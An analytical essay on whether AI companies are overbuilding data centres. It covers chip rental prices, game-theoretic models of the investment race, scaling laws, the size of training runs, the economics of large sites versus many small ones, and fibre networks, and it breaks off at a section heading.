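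Micron, a memory maker, now sells chips on five-year contracts that oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it takes them. Such contracts should discourage customers from ordering three times what they need, but the newswire 财联社 doubts they would survive a slump (*锁定万亿订单就能躺赚？*, 2026). It cites the chipmaker Microchip, which signed customers to long commitments during the 2021 shortage, then released them from those commitments or deferred their orders for years once the shortage had become a surplus. Microchip's chairman said the company would never force customers to buy things they didn't need. AI suppliers that want to keep their customers may well do the same.

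### When each machine does more work

The need for hardware can also fall while the use of AI rises. If better software let every machine do 50% more work, customers would need only 157 units to do the work of the 235 they were renting, and only 45% of the industry's capacity would be rented. Moving routine tasks to smaller models has the same effect, and MacCarthy and Klaus report that companies are already using software that sends each task to the cheapest adequate model.

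The builders answer that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Use would have to rise 50% to cancel the saving in this example. Recent evidence supports them. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Microsoft also says that when its engineers free up capacity, it sells that capacity within the quarter. But both observations come from a period of shortage, when customers were waiting for any capacity that became available, so they don't show how much extra use a price cut would bring once everyone who wanted computing already had it.

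### Can the builders slow down in time?

Hood's point that Microsoft could slow its processor orders if demand changed is a serious answer to the overbuilding question. On Bernstein's figures, a company that overestimated demand but cancelled the computers in time would waste about a third as much as one that had filled the site, and it could use the building later.

However, many commitments last far longer than a quarter, including Alphabet's purchase agreements and the data centre leases signed in 2026. In June, JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A company can review its spending every quarter and still have most of next year's spending already committed. Quarterly reviews also rely on the same queues and prices that mislead everyone in the example.

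Hood's plan also assumes that the buildings come before the chips, but if construction runs late, the chips can come first. According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), construction bottlenecks and higher financing costs have cooled AI companies' demand for Nvidia chips, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Tenants can also sometimes leave faster than owners can adjust. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, and Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips.

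Outside pressure may do more to slow the builders than their own reviews. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, and Parekh takes the fall as a sign that lenders doubt the cost and timing of the projects but not the technology. The analyst Paul Kedrosky thinks local opposition to the builders "might save them from themselves". MacCarthy and Klaus explain that if the industry can support 100 new data centres and companies plan 1,000, opponents who block some of them reduce the glut. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 43 gigawatts of data centres to open in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner guesses about 25.

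### What would prove the sceptics wrong

Chip rents are the best evidence of whether too much is being built, and in late 2026 that evidence is mixed. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh reports that B300 rents in actual deals have fallen 24% since mid-October. According to 财联社, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40% within a few weeks. Burry commented that if this was true, the decline had only just begun.

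Chip rents have fallen for a few weeks after a steep rise, which is too little evidence to settle whether too much is being built. Musk says prices for the large clusters used in training are still rising. Sing Tao Daily (2026) found that rents for the older H100 have risen by nearly 60% in a year, although some analysts think tight credit explains part of that. New American export rules have pushed chips meant for Chinese customers in South-East Asia back onto the American market, which would lower rents even if demand hadn't changed. The research firm IDC expects a shortage of AI capacity and no bubble, according to Koetsier's *IDC: AI bubble?* (2026).

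If something like 43 gigawatts opens in 2027 and still more in 2028, and tenants take it on multi-year contracts at rents that cover its full cost, the sceptics who doubt the amount being built will have been wrong about this round of building. Filling data centres at cut prices wouldn't refute them, and neither would rents that stayed high only because protesters and lenders had stopped half the projects.

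## How a race can be rational for each firm and wasteful for all

The executives and the sceptics can both be right, because the executives mostly describe what happens to one company if it builds too little, while the sceptics mostly describe the effect on the industry if everyone builds. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how companies that each make their best available choice can all end up worse off.

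In a hypothetical example, two cloud companies each decide whether to build a large new round of AI capacity or hold back. The table gives one company's total profit in made-up units. The rival faces the same choices and profits.

| | Rival holds | Rival builds | Rival builds, weaker market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Company builds | 50 | 15 | −10 |

In the first two columns, building earns the company 50 instead of 30 if the rival holds, because it wins customers the rival can't serve. If the rival builds, building earns 15 instead of 5. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, which economists call a dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and each earns 15, when each could have earned 30 if both had held. Neither company can do better by holding back alone, since its profit would drop to 5. Goswami (2026),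 in *The AI Investment Cycle*, thinks AI spending works like this and calls it a "strategic trap", though he doesn't regard the boom as necessarily irrational or disastrous.

The third column changes only the payoff when both companies build. Overbuilding now pushes prices so low that each loses 10. If one company builds, the other does best to hold and earn 5. There are two stable outcomes, each with one company building and the other holding, and both companies would rather be the builder. On these numbers, a company does better to build if it thinks its rival is less than 57% likely to build. If each builds with that probability, both build and lose money about a third of the time.

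Joining the race is rational for a company if it would earn more when everyone builds than it would by falling behind. In effect, Zuckerberg argues that a company that falls behind would earn very little. Sceptics who expect a glut argue that companies could lose money if they all build. Each company has to decide using estimates of both outcomes.

The table counts only the companies' profits and leaves out what customers gain from lower prices when both build.

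### Building early to keep rivals out

In the weaker market, a company gains if it can convince its rival that it will build no matter what. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, applied this idea to companies already in a market. If they have enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, the newcomer stays out, and some of that capacity may sit idle. Capacity deters entry partly because the owner can't undo the investment.

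An established company may threaten to flood the market with its idle capacity, but a newcomer will ignore the threat if it knows that flooding the market would hurt the company more than sharing it. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) analysed how an established company's investment shapes what a newcomer expects to happen after it enters. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes, Dixit showed that the idle capacity in Spence's model depended on a threat the company would not have carried out. Idle capacity can still make sense under other assumptions. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere, Faith and Kovenock, 2000), companies choose their capacity in turn and then compete on price. Because building takes time, an established company in this model may keep some capacity idle to deter a newcomer.

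The threat is fairly believable for data centres because most of the cost of a campus is spent by the time it opens, so the owner has good reason to keep renting out machines even at low prices. But a builder can't easily deter its rivals and reassure its investors at the same time. Hood tells investors that Microsoft could slow its processor orders if demand changed, and a rival who believes her has less reason to back off. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments would deter rivals better because they are harder to reverse.

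There is little sign that anyone has been deterred so far. All four hyperscalers raised their 2026 forecasts between January and July, although each could see what the others planned, and higher memory prices explain only some of the increase. Neoclouds have also kept entering the market, and companies that say they are short of capacity have no idle capacity with which to deter rivals. Deterrence probably explains little of the spending in 2026, though it could matter more once there is surplus capacity.

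### Taking customers from rivals

A new data centre can be profitable for its owner and still be a waste for society, if most of its customers would otherwise have used someone else's. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when this happens. In their model any company can enter a market by paying a fixed set-up cost, and a planner can choose the number of companies but not how they behave afterwards. The effect of one more company on society's total gain is

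W′(N) = π + N × (P − c′) × dq/dN

Here N is the number of companies, π is the profit of the newcomer, P is the price, c′ is the cost of making one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each company's output when another enters. The newcomer considers only π when deciding whether to enter. When it takes business from the others, dq/dN is negative, so society gains less than the newcomer earns. Companies keep entering until profit reaches zero, so the last to enter make society worse off.

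Suppose a new campus rents out $12 billion of computing a year and costs $10 billion a year, so its owner makes $2 billion. If $8 billion of those rentals were taken from rivals' data centres, only $4 billion of the computing is new. The rivals save perhaps $1 billion in electricity, so society spends $10 billion to get $5 billion of benefit.

In Mankiw and Whinston's simplest case, with identical products and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, seven companies enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The harm is much smaller than those numbers suggest, because competition also lowers prices. With seven companies instead of three, the loss is about 7.8% of the market's maximum possible value. If the companies behaved like a cartel and kept prices high, the loss could approach 50%. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus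 socially optimal entry*, showed that too many companies still tend to enter when companies get somewhat cheaper to run as they grow, which is relevant to data centres.

Differences between products can reverse the result. A newcomer that offers something new can't charge customers for all of its value, and if the value it can't charge for is larger than the business it takes from rivals, too few companies enter. Computing is closer to the identical-product case than AI models are, so the theory gives more reason to expect too many data centres than too many models. But it fits data centres only loosely, because it is about how many companies enter a market, and the hyperscalers are mostly deciding how much to build. AI companies most clearly duplicate fixed costs in designing chips and training leading models.

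### What waiting is worth

Companies facing this much uncertainty would normally have a good reason to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a review of the research, starts from the premise that companies can't recover the money they put into most investments but can usually delay investing until they know more. The ability to delay is worth money, and a company gives it up when it builds.

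Suppose a campus costs 100 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 160 or 60. Building now earns 10 on average. If the company can wait a year and build only if the value turns out to be 160, it earns 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average, ignoring the year of lost revenue. The project is therefore worth postponing even though building now looks profitable. Pindyck, an MIT economist, showed in a model of capacity choice that even under moderate uncertainty, a company should build much less capacity if it can't undo the investment than if it can.

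Competition destroys much of this value, because the opportunity may be gone in a year. If a rival is more than two-thirds likely to take the customers first, waiting is worth less than 10 and the company should build now. When many companies compete for the same customers, they invest as soon as a project barely covers its cost. Property economists explain in a similar way why developers sometimes start a wave of new buildings when demand is already falling. Each developer fears that another will take the remaining tenants first, so a city can end up with too many buildings even if its developers acted rationally.

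Competition can also make companies wait. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) models two companies where the second to enter has lower costs. Each has a reason to let the other go first, so entry is delayed significantly. The second company follows immediately only when demand is very high. AI has some of this second-mover advantage, since later chips do more work per dollar and later developers can learn from existing models. The current rush suggests that companies think demand is high enough to outweigh this advantage, or that the advantage is small.

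### Models of the AI race

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI. The simplest race model is a contest for a fixed prize, in which each company's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. Total spending reaches half the value of the prize with two identical companies and three-quarters with four. If spending adds nothing to the prize, all of it is wasted for society. Real AI spending also improves the products and enlarges the market, so less of it is waste.

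*The AI investment race* (2026), the working paper behind the BIS estimate of 50% overbuilding, models a contest of this kind for a few dominant positions, using data from company accounts and disclosed deals. When demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra customers, investment in the model is about three times the efficient level. If the 50% applied to the four hyperscalers' 2026 budgets, about $240 billion of their spending would be excess. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* adds that the sector's total gain, net of investment, shrinks as competition pushes capex up and could turn negative if AI disappoints.

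The 50% estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. A race model will produce overinvestment if its designers assume a big enough prize for coming first. The BIS report itself says more cautiously that companies may be partly driven by a perception that only a few players will dominate.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, interpret the same spending as a bet on a productivity boom. They reason that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow along with their spending, and they calculate how large a boom would justify that spending. The amount spent doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company would spend a lot whether it expected enormous profits or feared its rivals.

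It can also be rational for each company to race towards a goal even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this happens above a certain market size when companies race to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper is about the danger of the technology, not data centre spending, but the incentive resembles the one in Zuckerberg's argument.

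### Do leaders keep their lead?

The best evidence comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period, and after a year about 4% of its early share remained. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

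These figures overstate how quickly a leading model's revenue falls. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so a model that was still on sale a year later earned only about 8% less than before. A leading model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't fall at all in translation.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company's ability to build the next model loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a model version. A leader can therefore stay ahead, but only by continuing to spend. Competitors with smaller budgets also catch up. The Austrian foreign policy institute oiip describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models repeatedly close the gap to the best ones within months, though it doubts this will necessarily continue.

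Short leads weaken the reason to build first, but they don't always stop a race. In the first version of the example, suppose a company that builds alone earns only 28 instead of 50, because its lead soon disappears. If its rival holds, the company does better to hold too and earn 30. If its rival builds, the company still does better to build, earning 15 instead of 5. Both companies could then build only because each expects the other to.

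Zhang and colleagues disagree with the BIS paper about whether the race is wasteful. They find too little investment in models, because the business a new model takes from rivals is worth about three-quarters of the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. This is Mankiw and Whinston's exception for products that differ. The result depends on assumptions about how customers choose and how companies set prices, and it covers models, not data centres. Both findings could be true if the industry invests too little in better models and too much in the data centres that run them.

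### Can customers leave, and is computing a commodity?

On OpenRouter, a buyer can switch models by changing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues point out that these buyers are the customers most able to leave. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably move more slowly, because they have to test a new model in their own systems.

Moving a whole business to another cloud is harder, because its data and applications have to move too. Jassy's flywheel depends on this difficulty, but large customers already use several clouds, so a provider can lose new work to a rival without losing the old. Lock-in through contracts is easier to see. Anthropic has to pay Microsoft for capacity until 2033 but could leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

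Hyperscalers also tie AI labs to themselves by investing in them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a hyperscaler buys a stake in a lab, which then spends much of the money on that hyperscaler's cloud. Anthropic has committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips and pays AWS for cloud services. A lab that has adapted its software to one company's chips has some reason to stay with that company, but Anthropic still buys computing from six partners.

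The raw computing is much closer to a commodity. An Nvidia chip does the same calculations in a hyperscaler's data centre as in a neocloud's, and customers who need only the chips can choose the cheapest reliable supplier. If most AI demand comes from such customers, prices will fall quickly when everyone builds, and the true number in the table is closer to −10 than to 15. AWS's 39% operating margin suggests that its customers pay for more than hardware. But that margin covers all of AWS, including databases and storage that customers find hard to move, so it doesn't show how well protected the AI business is.

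### Buying capacity after a bust

A company that holds back may be able to rent or buy capacity cheaply if its rivals have built too much. The BIS working paper warns of fire sales in a bust, because AI hardware is specialised and has few other buyers. Low rents could also last a while. *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency*, which extends Mankiw and Whinston's model to markets where demand can disappoint, concludes that when demand turns out low, too few companies leave voluntarily if leaving would let them recover part of their fixed costs.

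The chance to buy cheap capacity after a bust makes falling behind less costly, but only if there is a bust. Suppose a rival is building, and a company will earn 15 by building too if demand holds up and lose 10 if it doesn't. If waiting earns 5 either way, building is the better choice when demand is more than 60% likely to hold up. If a company that waited could buy cheap capacity after a bust and earn 20 in that case, that likelihood would have to be more than 75% for building to be better. On these invented numbers, a company that is fairly optimistic about AI could still sensibly wait.

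Waiting for a bust also has practical problems. Chips bought afterwards will be older, and the cheap sites may be in the wrong places. If there is no bust, a company that waited will be short of capacity for years. The four hyperscalers would lose more from a shortage than a small company would, because they would be turning away customers who already buy other things from them.

### Spending to protect existing profits

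Much of this spending may be defensive, meant mainly to prevent a loss. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* made this argument about Microsoft, Amazon and Google when the cloud business was worth $250 billion a year, saying they "do not have the luxury to wait". They have more to defend now, since AWS alone brings in almost three-quarters of what the whole business did then.

Wang and Chen agree that hyperscaler capex is partly defensive but warn that it can still destroy value. Their test is whether yearly AI revenue covers depreciation (capex divided by the assets' useful life), running costs and a return on the money invested. Depreciation and electricity for Bernstein's Rubin campus come to about $8 billion a year, and a 10% return on the full cost adds about $4 billion. The campus therefore needs almost $12 billion of revenue a year, before staff and maintenance.

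If the campus earned only $9 billion, it would fail the test by about $3 billion. But suppose the company would lose customers worth $4 billion a year in profit without it. Building is then the right decision, even though the company ends up $3 billion a year worse off than before the race began. An investor asking whether the campus pays for itself and an executive asking what would have happened without it will therefore reach different answers, both correctly calculated.

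If rivals are spending to protect the same customers, much of their spending cancels out, as it does when both companies in the example build. The defensive argument is also hard to disprove, because nobody can observe the loss a company avoided. Alphabet may offer a partial test. If AI search products win back some of the growth its advertising business lost in 2026, that would support the defensive case for its spending. If growth keeps falling, Alphabet could still say it would have fallen faster without the investment.

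## Whether leading AI requires gigawatt campuses

The case for racing rests on the assumption that a company with more computing gets a better model, and the evidence for that is strong. The case for a gigawatt campus also depends on the computing having to be in one place. That is true of only some of the work AI companies do, and in 2026 even that work has mostly needed far less than a gigawatt.

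### Why more computing improves models

Training a large model begins with pretraining, in which the model reads huge amounts of text and learns to predict what comes next. Researchers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. In 2020 a team at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, which included Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that the loss follows a smooth curve. Researchers call it a scaling law:

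L = a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the number of calculations used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers measure. The 2020 team put b at about 0.05, which means that doubling the calculations cuts the loss by 3.4%, and each further 3.4% cut takes another doubling. Halving the loss would take about a million times as many calculations. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, got better results from the same amount of computing by training smaller models on more text, but returns still diminished.

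A small fall in the loss can still greatly improve what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A gain of that size goes with a 7.6-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can finish, measured by how long they take a person.

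After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, used OpenAI's loss figures to show how much this stage can add. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. The index scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

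Models also do better when they use more computing to answer a question. They can write out intermediate steps, or explore several lines of reasoning and drop the bad ones. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that this kind of AI has no natural saturation point, because models that generate their own practice data aren't limited by the supply of human text. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some recent models keep improving when given far more computing per task than they used in training. If so, a company can get better answers from an existing model by giving it more computing.

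Progress sped up when these methods arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best index scores to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Pretraining has also kept improving. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, though capability scores have not sped up to match.

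As of late 2026, companies have three ways to use computing power to improve AI. Of these, pretraining most needs large numbers of chips working closely together.

### What keeps the chips of one job together

A pretraining run splits the text and the model among thousands of chips. After every step the chips combine their results and update the model, and the next step can't begin until they have finished. One slow link or failed chip can therefore hold up the whole run.

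Data moves more slowly between racks than within one. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, each chip at the company's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its 72-chip rack. The links between racks carry 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second, one-eighteenth as much. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a calculation that exchange the most data inside one rack.

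Distance also adds delay. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, and a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do five billion in that time. Software reduces the idle time by giving chips other work while the data travels. Microsoft shortened the cables by building Fairwater on two storeys, so that racks connect to others above and below them as well as alongside.

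Chip failures matter more as a job grows. If each chip breaks down once in five years on average, a job running on all 250,000 or so chips of a gigawatt campus would lose one about every ten minutes. The operator has to save the model's progress often and keep spare machines on the same network, ready to take over. Failures are therefore a reason to keep a run's chips together, but also a reason not to use more chips than the run needs, since a job on a tenth of the campus would lose chips a tenth as often.

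This is why a company puts the chips for one run in one building or a few neighbouring ones. The power those buildings need depends on the size of the run. Microsoft is also linking its Fairwater sites so that several can share a job, which would further weaken the case for a single campus.

### How large the biggest training runs are

A gigawatt can power about 250,000 of Nvidia's current Rubin accelerators. Older chips are slower and draw less power, so analysts often measure computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a gigawatt of OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 670,000 a year later and 900,000 at the end of 2025.

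An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ training operations a second. If it runs at 40% of peak speed in practice, a gigawatt of OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips performs 3 × 10²⁵ operations a day.

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A gigawatt campus could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. The limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, replied that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. The table shows how much power each run would need if it lasted 90 days on the 2025 mix of chips.

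| Training run | Operations | Power for a 90-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | about 36 megawatts |
| Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 110 megawatts |
| Nesov's guess for the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | about 540 megawatts |
| A run four to five times larger, a year later | 6 to 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 2,100 to 2,700 megawatts |

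Training the same model in 30 days would take three times the power, but a 10²⁶ run would still fit on a site of about 110 megawatts.

The last row assumes that the largest training runs keep growing four to five times a year, the rate Epoch AI found, though Epoch's data on private models is thin after early 2025. If computing per watt keeps rising by about a third a year, as OpenAI's did, the run in that row would need some 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts in early 2028. To have a site ready by then, a company would have to be building it in 2026.

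That is the best technical argument for gigawatt campuses, but it depends on a chain of guesses. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training computing have typically been too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and he halved his estimate of the hardware involved after Kaplan's disclosure. His guess for the 2027 model could also be too high. If training that model needed only 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its successor would need only about 300 megawatts, even after a year of fivefold growth.

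### Getting more from the same computing

Kaplan attributes these small runs to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, which has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues estimated that this progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the end of 2025 would take less than 2 × 10²⁵ a year later.

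Hardware gains multiply algorithmic gains, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) noted. With computing per watt also rising by a third each year, the power needed to reproduce a model falls about eightfold annually. A training run that filled a gigawatt campus in early 2028 would need about 125 megawatts a year later.

The sixfold figure may be too high, or at least may not apply everywhere. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than doubled each year. Their models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and the study left out reinforcement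 learning and any secret methods the labs use.

The size of the models may account for part of the gap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% of the effort at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab with more computing power would get more out of the same idea, which gives it a reason to run large experiments as well as large final runs.

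Efficiency also doesn't remove the incentive to use more computing, because a lab with better methods and ten times the computing still beats a lab with only the methods. Wiesner and colleagues expect labs to use all the computing they save for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. The Claude figures show that a company can lead with runs of under 10²⁶ operations, but a run ten times larger might still have been worthwhile. Anthropic may have held back because a larger model costs more to run for customers or because it was short of chips.

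Estimates differ on how much of the progress comes from better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts it at perhaps 60% or 80%, with the rest coming from larger training runs and spending on data. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes large-scale research progress mostly to tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run at once and how soon it gets the results. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling computing alone speeds up progress by 37%. METR credits AI with 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration in research, but Tadepalli calculates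 that the share drops below half once he counts the extra computing Anthropic would have bought for its faster researchers. The exponents are assumptions, though he argues that his conclusion would hold with other values.

### Where the computing goes

If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, the way labs divide their computing matters more to the design of a campus than the size of the largest training run. Labs publish little about this division. Anthropic has begun to report some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives two of them for one week. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, and research led by AI systems used about 12%. Neither figure separates final training runs from experiments. *Pacing AI via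 Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs report the split between research, customers and idle machines every two weeks, but the percentages in its sample report are invented.

Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $75 million, based on Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing equipment. If Anthropic paid three times as much to rent the machines, the run would cost about $225 million, or only about 2% of that quarter's bill. More than 20 such runs would have to finish in one quarter to account for half the bill.

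One of the biggest runs, at 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.4 billion on the same assumptions, or 11% to 34% of a quarter's spending. Final runs could therefore take a large share of a lab's computing for a few months, but over a year most of the computing probably goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

The share is even smaller for the hyperscalers. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its own in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing, including the labs inside Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if their computing quadruples each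 year while the world's triples, their share of the total would rise from 20% to about 80% in five years. More of the world's chips would then belong to companies that train the largest models, but those companies also have the most customers to serve.

### What one very large site still saves

Many smaller sites could handle most of this work. Answering a customer's question takes only enough chips to hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter uses one byte, so it fits easily in a single Fairwater rack, which has 14 terabytes of shared memory. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems are the same kind of work as answering customers, and only the updates to the model need a large, tightly linked group of chips. Most experiments are smaller than the final run, although the methods Davidson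 describes need testing near full scale.

Labs already spread their work across sites. Anthropic uses Amazon's campus in Indiana, rents other capacity from Amazon and Google, and has rented all of Colossus 1, an xAI site in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Colossus 1 has roughly a third of the computing power that a gigawatt of OpenAI's 2025 chip mix would provide. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days.

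Large sites have practical advantages, but the savings look small beside the cost of the chips. One campus needs one set of permits, one main grid connection and one construction project, and it can order transformers and chillers in bulk. If that made everything except the computers 10% cheaper, Bernstein's campus would cost about $1.3 billion, or 3%, less.

There is even less to gain on electricity. Wiesner and colleagues report that hyperscale data centres already draw only about 1.1 watts for every watt their computers use, and that this ratio has stopped improving. Perfect cooling would save about 9% of the power bill, and ten 100-megawatt sites can have nearly the same ratio as one 1,000-megawatt site.

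A single campus also saves on staff, because ten sites need ten sets of guards, electricians and technicians on every shift. If ten sites needed 300 extra people at $200,000 a year each (both numbers are hypothetical), they would add $60 million a year, compared with $6.6 billion of depreciation.

A large site's main advantage is probably flexibility. Its owner can give most of the chips to one training run for two months, then divide them among hundreds of experiments, then rent them to customers. The owner of ten small sites can do all of that except the big training run, which would require fibre links good enough to join the sites. But small sites can each use spare capacity on a different part of the grid, while a gigawatt campus waits for new power lines.

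Building one large site instead of ten small ones is therefore unlikely to be a very expensive mistake. Bernstein estimates that a campus's internal networks cost about $4 billion in total, roughly a tenth of its $39.5 billion price, and the owner would need part of that anyway to connect the chips within each rack. If a company builds a gigawatt campus for a training run that never happens, it wastes at most a few billion dollars on connections, as long as it can find other work for the chips. If it can't, it wastes most of the $39.5 billion, but it would have wasted about as much by spreading the same chips over ten sites.

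## What the fibre networks are for and whether they will fill

Microsoft is building a fibre network so that distant sites can share one big training run, and fibre makers and telecom companies often cite AI when they announce new contracts. But training across sites accounts for only a small part of the fibre these companies are buying. Most of it will have to carry other traffic, and some may go unused for years.

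### Where the glass goes

Inside a data centre, fibre connects the racks to the switches that pass data between them. The cables are short, but a large campus needs a huge number of them. Fortune (2026) reports that they link tens of thousands of GPUs into a single cluster. Corning, an American glass company, signed contracts with Meta, Amazon and Nvidia in 2026, mainly for data-centre fibre.

Links between nearby buildings run from a few miles to a few dozen. Google is using high-bandwidth fibre to join three sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Long-haul fibre runs hundreds of miles between cities. The American network owners Zayo and Lumen are adding it for AI customers, and Google will use Verizon's long-haul fibre.

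Telecom companies use the most fibre, measured by length of strand. Verizon has ordered more than 80 million fibre miles for 2027 to 2032, much of it for connections to homes and offices. Lumen plans to add 30 million fibre miles between cities in the three years to the end of 2028. Companies don't publish totals for the fibre inside data centres, so the figures here are rough estimates. If each of a gigawatt campus's 250,000 accelerators needs two optical links, and each link has 16 strands 100 metres long, the campus would contain about 500,000 fibre miles. The four hyperscalers' 2026 budgets could buy about 18 such campuses, which would need about nine million fibre miles, slightly less than Lumen plans to add each year.

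### Linking Wisconsin and Atlanta

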